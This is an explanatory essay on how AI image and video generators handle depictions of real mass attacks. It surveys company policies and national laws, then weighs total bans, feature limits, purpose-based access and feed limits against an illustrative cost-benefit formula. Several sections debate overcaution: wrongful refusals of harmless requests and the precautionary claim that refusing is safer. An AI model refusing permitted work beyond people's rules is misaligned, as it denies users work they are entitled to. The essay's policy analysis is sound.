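Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* rule out "sensational, shocking, or gratuitous violence, whether real or fictional", but Google also considers whether the use is educational, documentary, artistic or scientific. The guidelines also rule out inaccurate news about ongoing violence that puts people in danger, which could cover a fake picture of an attack still under way. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) allows exceptions for similar purposes, or where a substantial public benefit outweighs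 the harm. *We’re updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, also from Google, mentions journalism, which the policy doesn't name.

Midjourney has long banned gore and visually shocking pictures. Meta's 2024 licence for its downloadable Llama 3 models prohibits using them to incite or promote violence, and xAI's 2025 acceptable use policy prohibits promoting serious harm to human life. Meta's licence is hard to enforce because the company can't see what people generate once they have downloaded a model.

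Most of these rules might not cover an admirer's heroic picture of a school attacker. The picture contains no gore, and if the attacker had no political cause, it arguably praises no extremist agenda. Anthropic's ban on glorifying graphic violence comes closest to covering it, but a user could object that the picture shows no violence.

### What the law covers

New Zealand's law is the broadest. The Films, Videos, and Publications Classification Act 1993 covers generated pictures and computer files as well as recordings, and makes it a crime to possess or share "objectionable" material. Material that promotes or supports extreme violence or cruelty is automatically objectionable. For other violent material, officials consider whether it encourages terrorism or other crimes, along with its artistic or educational merit, purpose and likely audience. In 2019 the chief censor banned a game that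 celebrated the Christchurch attack and cast the player as a white supremacist killer. A similar generated video would probably be illegal too, while a film like *Utøya: July 22* could be defended on its merit.

Australia's 2019 law on abhorrent violent material, passed within weeks of the Christchurch attack, requires online services to remove recordings of murder, terrorism and similar crimes. It applies only to recordings made by the perpetrator or an accomplice, so it does not cover generated scenes. Australia's classification law is closer to the imitation argument, because it requires officials to refuse to classify a film, publication or game that directly praises a terrorist act if the praise might lead someone to commit one. The law exempts material that is merely public discussion, entertainment or satire.

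In Britain, the Terrorism Act 2006 makes it a crime to publish words or images that glorify terrorism in a way that encourages people to copy it, if the publisher intends this or is reckless about it. But terrorism in British law requires a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. A video celebrating the Christchurch attacker could therefore be criminal, while one celebrating the Columbine attackers probably wouldn't be, although Columbine has inspired more known copycats.

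The United States protects most such depictions as free speech. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish advocacy of violence only if it is intended and likely to cause imminent lawless action. A picture of a massacre from the 1990s would rarely meet that test. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the research showed only correlations and small effects. American courts haven't settled whether a generator's output counts as speech. But the First Amendment restricts only governments, so a company may refuse depictions that the state could not ban.

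### Refusing every depiction

A total ban is simple to apply because the model doesn't have to judge whether a picture makes the attacker look heroic. An admirer of the attacker also can't get around it by claiming to be making a film. And a ban spares bereaved families some distress, whether or not such pictures lead to imitation.

A ban on depicting real attacks would block editors, directors and teachers as well as attackers' admirers, and it would miss much of what admirers make. The romantic and comic videos that Graphika found show attackers but no attack. A developer could block these videos by also refusing every picture of an attacker, but that would hinder work on news and history even more.

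The ban also needs limits. A ban that covered text would stop a chatbot from telling a pupil what happened on September 11, and one that covered all of history would include most massacres in most wars. A developer would probably restrict it to pictures and video, or to recent attacks, which would make the rule less simple.

### Refusing certain features

A narrower rule would let a model depict an attack, but not in ways that seem likely to encourage imitation. The guidelines for reporting suicide take this approach. Four features are obvious candidates for restriction, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

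| Feature | Evidence that it matters | What nobody has tested |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrating the attacker | Many copycats felt admiration or similarity, or wanted the same fame | Whether a heroic picture increases admiration more than a neutral one |
| The attacker's viewpoint | Script theory, and a few small trials in which playing a violent game had more effect than watching | Whether changing only the viewpoint makes a difference |
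| Usable detail | Suicides by a reported method rise more than suicides overall, and some attackers have learned from earlier ones | Whether detail in a generated scene adds to what archives already offer |
| Gore | None that separates gore from the rest of the story | Whether a graphic scene does more harm than a restrained one to susceptible viewers |

The strongest case is for withholding usable detail. Such detail can help someone plan an attack even if it inspires nobody, and few directors or teachers need it. OpenAI already forbids its models from giving detailed, actionable steps for harmful acts, even in answer to historical questions.

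No trial supports a rule against celebrating attackers, but such a rule would do little harm to legitimate work. It might block a satire or a drama about people who worship killers. A rule against showing the attacker's viewpoint would restrict art more. Gus Van Sant's film *Elephant* (2003), loosely based on Columbine, spends a lot of time with the two attackers without celebrating them.

Companies restrict gore more explicitly than any other feature, yet it has the least evidence linking it to imitation. The makers of *13 Reasons Why* believed that a graphic scene would deter viewers, and no study has shown whether they were right. A developer can still restrict gore because it upsets people, but that reason may call for a warning rather than a refusal.

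#### Putting such a rule into practice

A model can sometimes leave out part of the content and produce the rest. *Policy Maps* (Lam, Bigham and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for writing such rules as if-then statements. In one example, if a text contains both violence and graphic details, the model leaves out the details but keeps the violence.

The tool categorised texts correctly 85.8% of the time. As with the image filters in the previous section, a filter with that accuracy would still make many mistakes if most requests were harmless. If 100 out of 1,000 requests celebrated an attacker, about six in ten of the requests it flagged would be harmless. Celebration may also be harder to recognise than graphic detail, because it can depend on irony or on a symbol that only fans know.

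Removing a feature by mistake does less harm than refusing the whole request, as long as the user knows it was removed. A teacher who receives a softened picture of a massacre without being told could give pupils a false impression. OpenAI already requires its models to disclose what they omit to comply with local law, and a developer could require the same disclosure for features removed from depictions of real attacks.

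### Allowing by user or purpose

The same picture could be used in a film or on a fan page, so a developer might decide whether to allow a request based on who is asking and why. Anthropic already lets people working in cybersecurity or the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards, and OpenAI grants approved partners exceptions to some of its rules. A similar programme could give museums, newsrooms and film companies more freedom to depict real attacks.

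If users only have to state a purpose, they can lie. OpenAI recognises this problem in its rule against political persuasion aimed at a particular person. Its models won't tailor such arguments even to users who ask for help challenging their own views, because someone who wanted to manipulate another person could pretend to be that person. An admirer of an attacker could just as easily pretend to be a film director.

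Checking identities makes lying harder, but it mainly helps established institutions, which often need a generator least. A student director or a village association would have more trouble qualifying.

A company can also monitor users for signs of a bad purpose. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems that analyse what users write and do, and says the company revokes access when it detects that someone may be planning violence. This places little burden on most users, but it works better for detecting plans for violence than for judging admiration of attackers. Many Columbine fans don't condone the killings, so a system that treated every fan as a threat would mostly flag people who will never hurt anyone. Those users might then move to an unmonitored model.

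### Generating but limiting who sees it

A developer could allow a depiction but not show it to people who didn't ask for it. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* lists realistic graphic violence among the content the company removed from its Sora app's feed, in addition to its rules on what users could generate. A director could then try out a scene in private without a teenager coming across it while scrolling through the app. A video by an attacker's admirer would also get fewer of the approving comments that make attackers look famous.

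Limits on sharing don't stop people from downloading a video and posting it elsewhere. Admirers posted most of the Sora videos that Graphika found on TikTok and X, where OpenAI's feed rules had no effect. The limits also don't help a susceptible person who generates a video to watch alone.

Labels can reduce deception, though not reliably. *OpenAI's Sora* (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025) reports that a free online tool removed the visible watermark from a Sora video in about four minutes. Three fake videos of police detaining protesters still had their watermarks, yet they drew millions of views and many users appeared to believe them. OpenAI told the researchers that it could trace videos back to Sora with internal search tools, which might help investigators identify a fake.

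Age limits are more relevant to imitation, because many fans of attackers are minors, as were many copycats. OpenAI forbids using its services to expose minors to graphic violent content. But teenagers can lie about their age, and a romantic video of an attacker isn't graphic. For younger users, a developer could reasonably combine an age limit with a rule against celebrating attackers, since a 14-year-old is less likely to need such a picture for work.

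### Working out the trade-off

A developer can apply the earlier formula for attacks prevented to a particular rule by splitting E, the number of exposures, into R × q:

attacks averted = R × q × d × (1 − s)

R is the number of requests refused, and q is the share of those outputs that would have reached a susceptible person. As before, d is the added chance of an attack per exposure and s is the share of exposures that substitution replaces. For simplicity, the formula counts at most one susceptible viewer per output.

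The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose users request a million depictions of real attacks a year, and 900,000 of the requests are harmless. A total ban blocks all one million. Without the ban, one output in 100 would have reached a susceptible person, but 80% of those exposures would happen anyway through other tools. The ban therefore prevents 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 2,000 exposures a year.

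Suppose also that half of the harmless users find no substitute, and each loses something worth $2. The ban costs them $900,000 in total. If an attack kills five people and each life is valued at $10 million, preventing the attack is worth $50 million, even without counting injuries and grief.

Under a narrower rule, a model would refuse only depictions that celebrate the attacker. Suppose this rule prevents half as many exposures as the ban and leads the model to wrongly refuse 14% of the harmless requests, about the error rate that Lam and colleagues found for their tool. The rule would then cost harmless users $126,000.

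| Added chance of an attack per exposure (d) | Attacks averted per year by the ban | Net benefit of the ban | Net benefit of the narrower rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.002 | −$0.80 million | −$0.08 million |
| One in 100,000 | 0.02 | +$0.10 million | +$0.37 million |
| One in 10,000 | 0.2 | +$9.1 million | +$4.9 million |

The best choice depends on d, which nobody has measured. With these values, both rules do more harm than good if d is below about one in 400,000. The narrower rule is better between that and about one in 65,000, and the total ban is better above that.

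Existing research can only rule out very high values of d. If d were one in 1,000 and models never refused, the 10,000 susceptible exposures in this example would cause ten attacks a year, twice the number of public mass shootings in the United States. If d were one in 10,000, they would cause one attack a year, which researchers could not distinguish from ordinary variation. Ruling out even the higher value depends on the number of exposures, which is invented. Copycats also often act years later, so some of the attacks might not have happened yet.

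The value of d also varies between depictions. It may be higher for a heroic picture than for a diagram. A story about a young man who planned an attack and then sought help might even prevent an attack, just as stories of coping seem to reduce suicidal thoughts. If so, refusing to write that story would do harm.

If other tools replaced 95% of the exposures instead of 80%, both rules would prevent only a quarter as many attacks. OpenAI uses similar reasoning to let its models translate or summarise violent material that a user supplies, since someone who already has the material gains little from a new version. The exception doesn't let the model add new forbidden content, so it would be a poor argument for turning a written account of a massacre into a lifelike video, which would have to add much that the text leaves out.

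### Acting before anyone knows the risk

Supporters of refusal can argue that developers shouldn't wait for a measurement of d. Deaths in an attack can't be undone, while a refused user loses one picture and can often find another, so it seems sensible to risk refusing too much. A company can also relax a rule that turns out to be too strict, as Anthropic did with its ban on content inspired by real violence.

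This precautionary argument still depends on how likely the harm is, so it isn't enough to say that a depiction might inspire an attack. In the example above, suppose there is a 10% chance that d is one in 10,000, and otherwise it is zero. The average value of d is then one in 100,000, and both rules are justified. If the chance is only 1%, the average falls to one in a million, and neither rule is justified.

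Critics can reply that small losses to individual users add up. In the example, a harmless user loses one dollar on average, but the total is $900,000 a year. Some refusals would also hinder work worth far more than two dollars, such as a community's record of a massacre that nobody filmed.

They can also say that the same reasoning would restrict films and history books. There is better evidence that attackers studied news reports and books about earlier attacks than that any of them used a generated scene. Anyone who would refuse the scene because of a small, unmeasured risk has to explain why such a risk doesn't also justify withdrawing those books.

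Refusing to generate something new leaves every existing book and film available. Removing a history book takes away knowledge that may exist nowhere else, whereas nobody would have learned anything new from most refused pictures. This is the best reason to treat refusal and removal differently, and it is a good one, but it is weaker when the refused output is a chatbot's explanation of a little-known massacre, or a scene by someone who can't afford actors.

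A developer who adopts a precautionary rule should also decide in advance what evidence would change it. Otherwise a temporary rule could last indefinitely, because counting attacks will never show that a generator's refusals are unnecessary. The effect would be too small to detect. Other evidence could include a trial showing that heroic pictures of attackers don't increase admiration for them, or data showing that nearly everyone who is refused a picture gets the same one elsewhere.
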